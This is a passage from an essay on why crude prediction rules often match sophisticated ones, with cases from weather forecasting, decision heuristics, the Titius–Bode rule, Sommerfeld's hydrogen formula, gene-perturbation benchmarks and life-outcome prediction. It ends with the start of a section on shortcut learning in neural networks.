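A skill of 0.06 looks low for someone who warns of four eruptions in five. The Brier score counts a missed eruption and a false alarm as equally bad, but the islanders would consider a missed eruption worse. If evacuating would prevent all the harm from an eruption, it makes sense to evacuate on her warning whenever the evacuation itself would do less than 7.4% as much harm. For similar reasons, JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by a working group of meteorologists, accepts that airport forecasters may deliberately predict fog too often.

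*The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes 2,803 tornado forecasts that Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued in 1884 for districts in the central and eastern United States. Of these, 96.6% were right. Two months after Finley published his results, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. But Finley had correctly forecast 28 of the 51 tornadoes, with 72 false alarms. The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed subtracting the rate of false alarms from the rate of hits, which gives Finley 28/51 − 72/2,752, or 0.52, and gives a constant forecast of "no tornado" zero. Peirce treated the forecasts as a mixture, some from an infallible forecaster and the rest made at random, and used the score to estimate the infallible forecaster's share.

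### False consensus

Alexander worries most about people consulting several experts who all secretly use the same rule. You start 99.9% sure that something won't happen. Several experts agree, each claiming to have further evidence, and you end up 99.999% sure. If they were only using the rule you started with, you should have stayed at 99.9%.

How much an expert's "no" should change your estimate depends on how likely the expert was to say it even if an eruption was coming. The vulcanologist in the table says "no" in 99% of quiet years and 20% of eruption years, so her "no" multiplies the odds against an eruption by 0.99/0.2, or about 5. If three experts like her, with independent errors, all said "no", the odds would rise from 999 to 1 to about 121,000 to 1, which puts the probability of a quiet year just over 99.999%. A cultist says "no" every year, so the odds stay at 999 to 1 however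 many cultists agree.

In *Rock is Strong*, a reply to the essay, Zvi Mowshowitz mostly blames the listener. He argues that anyone who knows a rule is 99.9% accurate should expect the experts to know it too, and should barely change their confidence when the experts agree with it. He worries more about a rule that is right 90% of the time, because people could plausibly become much more than 90% confident after hearing experts who had copied it. Even then, he thinks some increase in confidence is fair, since the experts have at least confirmed that the case is a usual one.

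Mowshowitz also doubts that such accurate rules are common. One of Alexander's characters writes columns debunking strange-sounding ideas and is wrong about one drug. To be right 99.9% of the time, she would have to write about a thousand columns for each mistake, which would take ten years at two a week. Mowshowitz thinks warnings can do more harm than good, too. If only 2% of hurricane warnings come true and each one keeps the ships in port, the town may be better off with a forecaster who never issues a warning.

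In the volcano case, he thinks the queen got the behavior she rewarded. She should have worked out how often alarms should go off and grown suspicious when they stopped. She could also have had someone dump strange-smelling material near the volcano to see who reported it. That would have extended the test region to cases where the cult's rule fails.

These are good objections to the essay's numbers and its picture of experts, but they don't refute its argument about false consensus. That argument requires only a listener who, like the queen, can't tell which experts have looked at the lava.

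### Tomorrow resembles today

Forecasters call the rule of predicting no change "persistence." A skill score compares a forecast with an unskilled one, which is usually either persistence or climatology, the long-run average (Murphy 1992, *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*).

Predicting that tomorrow's temperature will equal today's, known as persistence, is better than always predicting the average only if one day resembles the next strongly enough. Suppose daily temperatures vary around a steady average with variance σ², and the correlation between one day and the next is r. Always predicting the average gives a mean squared error of σ², while persistence gives 2σ²(1 − r), so persistence is better when r is above one half. If temperatures typically stray 5 degrees from the average and r is 0.8, persistence has a typical error of 3.2 degrees.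 But if the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further day, it is only 0.21 after a week. Using today's temperature to predict next week's then gives a typical error of 6.3 degrees, which is worse than the 5 degrees from predicting the average.

A weighted mixture of persistence and the average does at least as well as either alone. In *An El Niño–Southern Oscillation Climatology and Persistence (CLIPER) Forecasting Scheme*, Knaff and Landsea (1997) built such a forecast for El Niño, the recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific. Their forecast combines persistence, the recent trend and climatology. They deliberately left out physics to give more sophisticated models a demanding "no-skill" forecast to beat.

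Persistence, the rule that tomorrow's weather will be like today's, fails when the weather changes. It misses the first day of every heatwave, but it predicts heat for the second day because the first was hot.

### Take-the-best

A group of psychologists around Gerd Gigerenzer argues that crude rules are more than a way of getting by on easy cases. They build on Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1950s that the structure of an environment can let an organism choose well by simple means. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, call a heuristic, or rule of thumb, ecologically rational to the degree that it suits the structure of its environment. On this view, a heuristic can be judged good or bad only relative to a particular environment.

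Their best-known heuristic, take-the-best, is for deciding which of two things ranks higher on some scale, such as which of two German cities has more people. The available cues are yes-or-no facts, for instance whether a city has a football team in the top league. It works like this:

1. Rank the cues by validity. A cue's validity is the number of correct answers it gives divided by the number of pairs on which it gives any answer.
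2. Look up the most valid cue for both cities.
3. If one city has the feature and the other lacks it, choose the city that has it and stop.
4. Otherwise go on to the next cue, and guess if the cues run out.

A city with a top-league team therefore beats a city without one, even if every cue further down the list favours the other city.

Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested take-the-best in 20 environments, including dropout rates at Chicago high schools and the fertility of fish. The main rival was multiple regression, which gives each cue a numerical weight, chosen to fit the known cases as closely as possible, and adds everything up. They also tried a simple tally of the cues for and against, and a version of take-the-best that checks the cues in random order. Todd and Gigerenzer give the averages:

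| Method | Cues used | Correct on known cases | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tally | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Cues in random order | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression was the best method on the cases it had been fitted to, but its score fell nine points on new ones, while take-the-best's fell only four. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) recall in *Homo Heuristicus* that when they asked experienced decision theorists to predict the result, the theorists consistently expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 points worse than regression.

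Nick Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with a neural network and other flexible methods on the city data. Take-the-best did as well as the others only when the methods had trained on no more than about 40% of the cities. Henry Brighton replied that Chater's group had included the training cities in the test, which favours methods that fit those cities too closely. When he tested on new cities only, take-the-best did better than the other methods at every sample size.

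### Bias and variance

It seems odd that throwing information away should improve predictions. The standard explanation splits a method's expected error into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise.

Training a method many times, each time on a different random sample from the same source, produces a range of predictions. Bias is the gap between their average and the truth. Variance measures how widely they scatter around that average, and noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict. A flexible method can match almost any pattern, so its bias is low, but it also matches accidents of the particular sample, so its variance is high.

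For a 1 m pendulum released at 10 degrees, the novice's formula for the period has a bias of about 0.004 seconds and no variance, since it doesn't depend on any timings. Timing single swings by hand and averaging them has no bias if each timing is typically off by a tenth of a second in either direction, but the average has a variance of 0.01/n after n timings. It takes nearly 700 timings before the average is expected to be closer to the true period than the formula is.

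Gigerenzer and Brighton also show that a simpler curve can predict better than one that fits the data more closely. They fitted polynomial curves to random samples of 30 days from London's daily temperatures in 2000. Curves with more terms fitted the sample better, but curves of degree 4 best predicted the other days. In a further simulation where they knew the true curve was of degree 3, a curve of degree 2 predicted better than one of degree 10, even though a degree-2 curve could not match the true one.

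Take-the-best keeps its variance low by ignoring how the cues depend on one another. Estimating those dependencies from a few dozen cases introduces more error than it removes. The same reasoning applies to investment. A study of seven investment problems compared 14 optimising models with the rule of splitting the money equally among the options. The models had ten years of stock data to learn from, but none consistently earned more than the equal split.

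Multiple regression may be too weak a comparison, because statisticians can lower its variance too. They can shrink its weights towards zero, for example, though this adds some bias. In *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, Şimşek found that shrinking raised accuracy in most of 51 data sets, sometimes by a lot, but by only about 1% on average. That alone wouldn't close a three-point gap. However, Şimşek trained on nearly all the data each time, and shrinking should help more when data are scarcer.

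Gigerenzer and Brighton conclude that the world's simplicity is not why simple rules win. That describes the stock market fairly well, but low variance can't be the whole explanation. A rule that always picks whichever of two cities comes first in the alphabet has no variance and is right about half the time. A crude rule also has to be roughly right, and whether it is depends on the environment.

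### When one cue outweighs all the others

Take-the-best settles each question on a single cue. To see when this loses nothing, compare it with a rule that adds up all the cues with weights w₁, w₂, …, w_k, from the largest to the smallest. Both rules always give the same answer if the cues are yes-or-no, the weights are positive, take-the-best uses the same order, and each weight is larger than all the later ones together:

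wᵢ > wᵢ₊₁ + wᵢ₊₂ + … + w_k.

The weights 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 meet this condition. If the first cue favours one city, the other three add up to at most 0.875 for the other city, so they can't change the answer. With weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.6, the two smaller cues together could outweigh the largest.

Exact weights like these are uncommon. In yes-or-no versions of the 51 data sets, Şimşek found that on average 17% of the fitted rules had them, and in 32 of the data sets practically none did. Yet in the median data set, the first cue that distinguished the two objects gave the same answer as the full weighted sum 96% of the time with yes-or-no cues, and 85% of the time with the original numerical cues. One reason is that the cues often agree. In about half of the yes-or-no comparisons, no two cues favoured different objects, so the order of the cues made no difference.

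Many everyday comparisons are therefore easy enough that a rule that looks at one cue adds little bias. But such a rule doesn't always win. Gigerenzer and Brighton built an artificial environment in which take-the-best had no bias, yet it lost to a variant that accounts for dependencies between cues, because the variant had lower variance.

Crude rules therefore succeed in two ways. For a quiet volcano, or a pendulum's narrow swings timed with a stopwatch in the workshop, hardly any method could be much more accurate. In the 20 environments, take-the-best was wrong in 29% of new cases but still did better than other methods trained on the same data. A more flexible method might overtake it with more data.

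### Are well-fitted rules lucky?

Fielders running to catch a high ball can ignore wind, spin and speed. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a simple rule that dogs also use to catch a Frisbee. Fielders fix their gaze on the ball and adjust their running speed to keep the angle of their gaze constant, which brings them to where the ball comes down. Most couldn't say why this works, or even that they are doing it.

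Predictors that learn a crude rule, as Clever Hans did, learn it because it works where they use it, so their success isn't luck. Natural selection can also favor a habit because it works. Norway rats prefer food they have smelled on other rats' breath, and the preference presumably spread because such food was usually safe.

But selection can only fit a rule to things that happen often enough to affect it. The volcano cult was also a product of selection, because the queen's promotions favoured it for centuries, and that is why it succeeded in quiet years. There had been no eruption, so those promotions didn't depend on what the advisers would say before one. Similarly, evolution can't have prepared an animal for a danger that none of its ancestors met.

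### When the environment changes

Todd and Gigerenzer expect simple rules to cope fairly well with change. A rule that uses only the strongest cues has little detail to go out of date, and they think strong cues tend to stay strong. For example, April is rainy year after year in northern places, while the flowers in May depend on many things that vary. This is plausible, but the contest in the 20 environments doesn't test it. The new cases came from the same data sets as the old ones, so the results show that take-the-best copes with small samples, not with a changed world. Relying on one cue is also risky, because if the top cue stops working, every answer that depends on it becomes unreliable and no other cue can correct it.

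The philosopher Kim Sterelny raised a more specific objection in 2003. He argued that simple rules do well in environments that don't respond to them, and that catching a liar is a different problem from catching a ball. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, answer with a computer tournament. Ten strategies played one-off games against each other in 969 environments, which differed in how many moves the players had, how far their interests conflicted and how many of the payoffs they could see. One simple strategy was to choose the move with the best average payoff, assuming that the opponent moves at random. Hertwig and colleagues argue that simple rules may be especially useful against other people because their behaviour is so hard to predict, which is the same reason such rules help with noisy data.

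That answers only part of the objection, because in one-off games an opponent has no chance to study your rule and exploit it, as a practised liar would. Mowshowitz gives an example where people do exploit a rule. An interviewer who hires whoever went to the best college may do very well while few others use the rule. It gets worse as more employers adopt it, because some people will concentrate on getting the credential and learn little else, and the best graduates will have gone to other firms.

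Changes like this are less dangerous to someone who is ready to drop the rule. Mowshowitz points out that a real guard, unlike a rock, would get up if he heard things being smashed, even if he treats almost every other noise as the wind.

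## Success in simple regions: planets, hydrogen, genes and life outcomes

The pendulum formula's success is easy to explain because anyone in the workshop can see how narrow the swings are. Scientists usually have to work out why a rule succeeded from its record of hits and misses, sometimes long after the rule became famous. They still argue about whether two celebrated successes in astronomy and physics were luck. In two more recent cases, from biology and sociology, complicated models looked good until someone compared them with crude ones.

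### The Titius–Bode rule

In 1766 the German astronomer Johann Daniel Titius inserted a rule for the distances of the planets into a book he was translating. Another German astronomer, Johann Elert Bode, soon made it famous. The rule is

a = 0.4 + 0.3 · 2ⁿ,

where a is a planet's average distance from the Sun in astronomical units (AU), and 1 AU is the Earth's own distance. Venus has n = 0, the Earth has n = 1, and so on outwards. Mercury needs special treatment. Its distance is simply 0.4, as if n were minus infinity.

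| Body | n | Rule (AU) | Actual (AU) | Error | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | −∞ | 0.4 | 0.39 | +3% | ancient |
| Venus | 0 | 0.7 | 0.72 | −3% | ancient |
| Earth | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0% | n/a |
| Mars | 2 | 1.6 | 1.52 | +5% | ancient |
| Ceres | 3 | 2.8 | 2.77 | +1% | 1801 |
| Jupiter | 4 | 5.2 | 5.20 | 0% | ancient |
| Saturn | 5 | 10.0 | 9.6 | +4% | ancient |
| Uranus | 6 | 19.6 | 19.2 | +2% | 1781 |
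| Neptune | 7 | 38.8 | 30.1 | +29% | 1846 |
| Pluto | 8 | 77.2 | 39.5 | +95% | 1930 |

Titius knew of only six planets, and he had to leave a gap at n = 3. Then William Herschel discovered Uranus at almost exactly the distance the rule gave for the next planet. Astronomers began to take the gap seriously, and some organised a search for the missing planet. Giuseppe Piazzi, who was not part of the search, found Ceres in the gap on New Year's Day 1801 while cataloguing stars in Palermo. The rule had correctly predicted the distances of two unknown bodies, but it failed badly on the next two.

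Uranus was a fair but not very severe test of the rule. Each planet known in 1766 was between 1.4 and 3.4 times as far from the Sun as the one before it. If the planet after Saturn was equally likely to be anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale, a guess in the middle would have come within 2% about one time in twenty. Ceres was an easier test. Anyone who thought the planets were evenly spaced by ratio, with one missing between Mars and Jupiter, would have put it at √(1.52 × 5.20) = 2.81 AU without using Titius's rule. The asteroid belt is also wide, from about 2.1 to 3.3 AU, so a prediction could be some way off and still have an asteroid near it.

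### Planets that keep their distance

Planets may be evenly spaced by ratio because they can't stay in stable orbits if they are too close together. Hayes and Tremaine (1997) tested this explanation in *Fitting random stable solar systems to Titius-Bode laws*, measuring closeness in Hill radii. A planet's Hill radius is roughly the distance within which its own gravity matters more than the Sun's, and it grows in proportion to the planet's distance from the Sun.

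A minimum spacing of this kind leads to regular ratios. Suppose every planet clears a band on either side of its orbit, and the band's width is a fraction V of the planet's distance. If the planets are packed as tightly as possible, each orbit is (1 + V)/(1 − V) times as large as the one inside it. With V = 0.25, each planet is 1.67 times as far out as the last. Looser packing makes the ratios less regular, but they still can't be very small.

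Hayes and Tremaine drew nine random distances between 0.2 and 50 AU, evenly on a logarithmic scale, and discarded any system whose planets were too close together. They made 4,096 systems for each of several spacing requirements and fitted a curve of Titius's type, a + b·cⁱ, to each system, choosing the best a, b and c. With no minimum spacing, the average misfit was three to six times smaller for our Solar System than for the random ones. With stricter spacing, this advantage disappeared. When they allowed no gap in the sequence, 15% to 70% of the random systems fitted better than ours, depending on the spacing requirement and how many planets they left out.

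Hayes and Tremaine then gave the random systems the same exceptions that astronomers have historically given ours. The fit could leave one gap, as between Mars and Jupiter, and ignore up to three planets, as some versions of the rule ignore Mercury, Neptune and Pluto. Our system's misfit was now 10 to 30 times smaller than the random average. Hayes and Tremaine give this little weight, because people had chosen those exceptions to make our system fit. This is luck of selection again, as with the callers of coin tosses, but here the selection was among exceptions to a rule. The statistician Bradley Efron remarked in 1971 that fitting three parameters to ten points with three exceptions takes one to "the far edge of the known world".

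Planets around other stars are a better test of the rule, because it wasn't designed to fit them. Krommydas and Scardigli (2025), in *Exponential distance relation (aka Titius–Bode rule) in extra solar planetary systems*, examined 32 systems with at least five planets, including ours. They dropped the 0.4 and used a more general rule, in which each orbit is a constant multiple of the last and every system has its own multiple. They measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in the logarithms of the planets' periods that the rule accounts for, and found that it was at least 0.95 in 25 of the 32 systems. They also compared the systems with 4,000 randomly generated ones and concluded that chance is not a reasonable explanation of the rule.

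An R² of 0.95 is less impressive than it sounds, because any list of numbers in increasing order fits a rising line fairly well. Krommydas and Scardigli's random systems averaged 0.905, against 0.966 for the real ones. The general rule has an R² of 0.993 for our own Solar System, yet it places Uranus at 15.7 AU, which is 18% too close to the Sun. The random systems also had no minimum spacing, so the comparison doesn't show whether real systems are more regular than stability requires. Krommydas and Scardigli take Hayes and Tremaine's result as support, arguing that it makes the regularity a real property of planetary systems. That seems right, but it is a much weaker claim than Titius's. *Evolution of Mean Orbital Spacing in Planetary and Satellite Systems* (2026), however, maintains that the distances of planets and moons have more structure than random spacing can account for.

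Krommydas and Scardigli also predict seven undiscovered planets, including one orbiting the star Kepler-186 every 56 days. Finding several of them would be good evidence, but the improved fits that suggested them are not, because Hayes and Tremaine found that inserting a gap improved the fit in about 65% of cases anyway.

Titius's success came partly from a real pattern. He saw that the distances of six planets grow by a roughly steady ratio, and whatever spaced those six probably spaced Uranus too. But nothing we know about planets favours the 0.4, 0.3 and exact doubling in his rule, so getting Uranus right to within 2% was probably luck. Astronomers before 1846 couldn't separate the pattern from the luck, because the steady ratio and the exact numbers had both passed every test.

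### Sommerfeld's formula for hydrogen

The second case is harder, because the rule is far more accurate and came from a serious theory. Glowing hydrogen gives off light only at certain frequencies, which show up as lines in its spectrum. In 1913 Niels Bohr explained the main lines by supposing that the electron circles the nucleus in one of a fixed set of orbits, each with its own energy, and gives off light when it drops to a lower orbit. But a good spectroscope shows that each line is two or more lines very close together. Bohr's model could not explain this fine structure.

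In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld improved the model. He let the orbits be ellipses, which needed a second whole number to describe their shape, and he allowed for relativity, which makes the electron heavier when it moves faster. He derived the energies

E = mc² / √(1 + α² / (n − k + √(k² − α²))²),

where m is the electron's mass, c is the speed of light, and α is a constant of about 1/137. The whole number n sets the size of the orbit and k, which runs from 1 to n, sets its shape.

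Paul Dirac's quantum theory of 1928 has no orbits. It gives

E = mc² / √(1 + α² / (n − (j + ½) + √((j + ½)² − α²))²),

where j, the electron's total angular momentum, can be ½, 3/2, 5/2 and so on. Since j + ½ is always a whole number, it can take over the role of k, and the two formulas give exactly the same energies. The effect they describe is tiny. For n = 2, the energies for k = 1 and k = 2 differ by about one part in 75,000 of the energy that binds the electron.

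Sommerfeld's picture of the atom was badly wrong. Electrons don't travel along paths, as wave mechanics later showed, and they have spin, a built-in angular momentum that nobody had thought of in 1916. Modern textbooks use spin to explain the fine structure. The philosopher Peter Vickers regards the case as the hardest historical challenge to scientific realism, the view that a theory with very successful predictions is probably at least roughly true. In *Sommerfeld's Miracle*, he points out that the first version of modern quantum mechanics, from 1925, predicts the fine structure less well than Sommerfeld's theory does. Mainstream physicists in 1925 still thought Sommerfeld had the complete truth about hydrogen.

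But the approach gave the wrong brightness for the lines and failed for atoms with several electrons, starting with helium. Hydrogen is a simple region for atomic theories because it has one nucleus and one electron, so there is no repulsion between electrons. Even for hydrogen, the formula is not exact. Sommerfeld's and Dirac's formulas both give equal energies for two states with the same quantum numbers n and j, but in 1947 Willis Lamb and Robert Retherford found that the energies differ by about a tenth of the fine-structure gap.

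### Did two mistakes cancel?

In 1951 Wolfgang Yourgrau and Stanley Mandelstam suggested that Sommerfeld had made two mistakes that happened to cancel. Stefan Keppeler later reached a similar conclusion by deriving the formula from an approximation to Dirac's theory.

Sommerfeld may have reached the right formula because the two corrections he didn't know about, wave mechanics and spin, cancel out. If you keep relativity and add wave mechanics but leave out spin, you get his formula with ℓ + ½ in place of the whole number k, where ℓ is 0, 1, 2 and so on. This makes the gap in the n = 2 level 8/3 times its correct width. Adding spin then replaces ℓ + ½ with j + ½, which is a whole number again. On this reading, Sommerfeld was right by luck, like the person who took a rock for a sheep when there was a real sheep behind it.

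Lawrence Biedenharn disagreed, concluding that Sommerfeld's success was not blind luck. He set up Dirac's problem differently and found that wave mechanics by itself made no difference to the answer, so Sommerfeld's omission of it couldn't be one of two mistakes that cancelled. He also found a detailed correspondence between Sommerfeld's calculation and the quantum one. In his essay, Vickers finds this promising but incomplete, because Biedenharn did not show that Sommerfeld's derivation works without orbits, or that Dirac's works without spin. But in *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism*, Vickers (2018) goes further and defends the realist, arguing that enough of the relevant structure carries over from the old theory to the new one to explain the old one's success.

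Even if Vickers is right about why the formula works, Sommerfeld may not have had a good reason to arrive at it. Vickers says it would still be a kind of miracle for someone to hit on the right structure by thinking about classical orbits. He doesn't think this should worry realists, who only need a way to avoid believing the false parts of a successful theory.

We can apply the test from the engineer and the novice by supposing that electrons had no spin. Sommerfeld's derivation did not depend on whether electrons spin, so he would have reached the same formula, but the fine structure would have been different. It therefore seems fair to call the derivation lucky, even if the two theories share a structure. The physicists who kept using the formula for hydrogen because it matched the measured lines were not lucky in this way, because they would have dropped it if the lines had been elsewhere.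 They were mistaken, though, in thinking that the match also confirmed the orbits.

### Deep learning against addition

Biologists want to know how turning a gene up or down affects a cell. Changing one gene alters the activity of many others, and there are too many genes, gene pairs and cell types to test every combination. Several groups have therefore trained foundation models on measurements from millions of single cells. Foundation models are large neural networks that learn from broad data before being adapted to particular tasks. Two of these models, scGPT and scFoundation, were presented as able to predict the effects of such gene changes, called perturbations.

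*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared five foundation models and two other deep-learning models with some deliberately crude rules. The data came from an experiment on a leukaemia cell line in which biologists had increased the activity of 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other 62 pairs. The researchers repeated this with five random splits.

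One crude rule, "no change", predicts that the cell stays as it was. The other adds up the separate effects:

ŷ = y_A + y_B − y₀,

where y_A and y_B are the measured activities after turning up gene A or gene B alone, and y₀ is the activity in untouched cells. The activities are logarithms, so if A doubles the activity of some third gene and B triples it, the rule predicts that together they multiply it by six. It uses no data on pairs at all.

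All seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive rule. The main reason is that genes mostly act separately, so most of the test region for gene pairs is simple. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues looked at the 1,000 most active genes for each of the 124 pairs and detected a departure from the sum in only about 4% of these 124,000 cases.

A sophisticated model would be useful for the remaining 4%, since addition can never predict them. But none of the models was better at finding them than "no change". "No change" can find some because most departures are cases in which the joint effect is smaller than the sum, and a rule that always predicts no effect points in the right direction for those. The models also mostly predicted departures of this kind, and rarely predicted the opposite kind correctly. For most genes, three of the models made the same prediction regardless of which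 genes had been turned up.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also tested single genes that the models had not seen perturbed, using three more datasets. Here the crude rule was to predict the average result over all the perturbations in the training data. No deep-learning model consistently beat this rule or a simple linear model. A linear model that had learned how perturbations resemble each other from a separate perturbation dataset beat everything else. The deep-learning models had looked better in their original publications partly because they were compared with weak baselines. In scGPT's case, the linear baseline seems to have predicted no change for every gene it hadn't seen.

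### Are the measures to blame?

Other researchers replied that the scoring was at fault. According to *Diversity by Design* (Mejia, Miller and colleagues, 2025), common measures give a model a good score for predicting the average whenever the untouched cells differ in some general way from all the perturbed ones, or when few genes respond. Miller and colleagues then argued that the negative results come largely from the measures, not the models (*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*).

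They have a point about the measures. In *Systema*, Viñas Torné and colleagues found that simple averages did about as well as three established models on ten datasets, and attributed much of the apparent success to effects that all perturbations share. One remedy is to measure each prediction against the average perturbed cell instead of the unperturbed one. In their November 2025 talk *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze agree that this removes the shared effects, but add that it is then unclear what a good baseline would be.

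Work from 2026 suggests that models can learn something beyond the training average, though not much so far, and that large networks are not clearly the best way to learn it. *AmbiModBench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the average's score from each model's score. In one human cell line, an older statistical method called kernel ridge regression was 2.31 percentage points better than the average at predicting the direction of change in the 100 most affected genes (95% interval 1.45 to 3.18), so the gain is small but probably real. There was no gain on a second dataset, and the result on a third was inconclusive.

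In *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods on six datasets. The best was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. It used a standard catalogue of what biologists know about each gene, and it beat both the linear models and the neural networks. They also found a flaw in one common way of scoring. Many methods predict one profile per perturbation, and the scoring software copies it to match the number of cells, so a statistical test treats 100 copies as 100 separate measurements. This made 67% of the predicted changes look significant, even some minuscule ones. On the measure this affected most, the winning method changed 87% of the time when the number of genes compared was changed.

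*Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026) tested several newer networks, including STATE and TxPert, and reported that a training-set average still scored highest on a standard correlation measure.

*Where Simple Baselines Fail* sorts perturbations from nine datasets by how much a simple rule explains. Simple rules nearly solved about 40% of the evaluations but missed a repeatable signal in others. A model's average score depends heavily on how many of the cases are easy, so it may be a mistake to ask which method wins overall.

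People can also make a region simple without meaning to, by selecting cases on which a simple rule does well. In *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, Sun, Zhu and Chen tested a rule that gives each gene its most common answer, whatever the perturbation. The rule was right 62 to 80% of the time on curated benchmarks, but its performance collapsed on the full, unfiltered data.

Anyone who had checked that gene effects mostly add up had reason to expect the additive rule to succeed. Trained networks predicted the shared response because learning it reduced their errors. But a biologist who sees a high score and uses the model to choose which gene to study next may choose poorly. That choice depends on how genes differ, and a model can score well while predicting almost nothing about the differences.

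### Life outcomes

In the gene experiments, the crude rules were often fairly accurate, but a crude rule can also match a complicated one when both predict poorly. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) found this for most of the 484 life outcomes they tried to predict in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*.

They used a survey that has followed children born in large American cities between 1998 and 2000 and includes extra families with unmarried parents. From more than 15,000 pieces of information collected between birth and age 9, they predicted outcomes at age 15, such as school suspensions, health and household income. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The results so far come from 2,121 families, half the sample, because they are keeping the other half for a final check.

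They report accuracy as R², here computed on families that the model did not train on:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where yᵢ is the outcome for family i, ŷᵢ is the prediction and ȳ is the average in the training data. This has the same form as the meteorologists' skill score, with the average as the reference forecast. Cantrell and colleagues use the word "skill" for something more demanding. They take the R² of the selected model and subtract the R² of a benchmark that uses only one piece of information, the one with the strongest linear association with the outcome.

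The median R² was 0.03, which means that the typical error was only about 1.5% smaller than if they had predicted the average for everyone. For 31% of the outcomes the selected model did no better than the average. Median skill was 0.01. Even among the most accurate tenth of the models, where the median R² was 0.35, median skill was only 0.06. A few outcomes were much more predictable than the rest:

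| Outcome at age 15 | R², selected model | R², one feature | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caregiver married to the other biological parent | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| Height | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Body mass index, as a percentile | 0.51 | 0.53 | −0.02 |
| Asthma diagnosis | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.01 |

The income result shows why accuracy and skill need separate figures. A single feature predicted income as well as machine learning did, but someone who saw only the R² of 0.53, which would stand out in this field, might credit the machine learning. Most of the outcomes in the table tend to last from childhood into the teens, so the benchmark is probably a form of persistence.

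Height looks like the exception because it has by far the highest skill score in the table. Cantrell and colleagues found that the benchmark used only one feature, the child's sex. When they added the child's height percentile at age 9, the benchmark's R² rose to 0.62, the same as the selected model's. The complicated procedure had beaten the benchmark mainly because the benchmark lacked this obvious feature, so a high skill score can simply mean that the baseline was too crude.

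Low accuracy does not prove that lives are unpredictable. A couple of thousand families may be too few to learn from, and Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods but did not try some newer ones that might do better. Still, their results are close to those of an earlier competition in which hundreds of researchers tried to predict six outcomes from the same survey. The best entries only modestly beat a model with four variables that an expert had chosen.

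Cantrell and colleagues had thousands of models to choose from for each outcome, and a model could score best by luck. To guard against this, they chose the model on some families and scored it on others. For 31% of outcomes, the one-feature benchmark beat the selected model. The benchmark had been among the candidates, but another model had happened to do better on the families used for choosing.

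This protects the scores against one kind of luck but not against a change in the world. All the families belonged to the same generation, and Cantrell and colleagues measured their outcomes at the same time. A welfare agency that trained a model on these children would have to use it on younger ones. If the agency never checked whether the old patterns still held, it would be relying, like the novice, on conditions that had played no part in its choice.

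## Shortcuts: how a learner comes to rely on the wrong cue

A shortcut relies on something that merely correlates with the answer, as predictor B did when it predicted a pendulum's period from the metal of its bob. The novice's pendulum formula, by contrast, goes wrong only because it leaves out the width of the swing. Neural networks, models made of layers of simple adjustable units, often learn shortcuts from their training data without anyone designing them, sometimes even when they could learn a better rule.

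### Nested classes of rule

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures that followed this pattern, but no better than guessing when position was unrelated to shape, because it had learned to use position instead of shape to tell them apart.

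Geirhos and colleagues sort the possible rules for such a task into four classes, each contained in the one before:

1. All possible rules, including useless ones such as "if there is a white pixel, it's a star".
2. Rules that fit the training data. Some of these fit nothing else and fail on new pictures from the same source.
3. Rules that also pass the usual test, on held-back pictures from the same source.
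4. The intended solution, which keeps working when the pictures change in ways that shouldn't matter.

A shortcut is a rule that passes the usual test but isn't the intended solution. At least three rules pass the usual test for telling stars from moons: going by shape, going by position, and counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Varying the sizes at random would expose the pixel-counting rule, and varying the positions exposes the position rule, which is the one the network learned.

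This definition is too broad for some purposes. It also counts the novice's formula as a shortcut, because the formula fits a log of narrow swings, passes a test on held-back swings and fails on wide ones. To distinguish the formula from predictor B, a definition has to refer to the features a rule uses.

### Core and spurious features

Researchers still have no agreed formal definition of a shortcut feature, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, offer a fairly clean one. They split a predictor's input into two parts, z_core and z_spurious, that meet two conditions. If y is the answer, the conditions amount to

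training: P(y | z_core, z_spurious) ≠ P(y | z_core)

deployment: P(y | z_core, z_spurious) = P(y | z_core).

During training, the spurious feature carries information about the answer that the core feature lacks, but it carries none once the predictor is in use. In shortcut learning, the predictor relies on the spurious feature.

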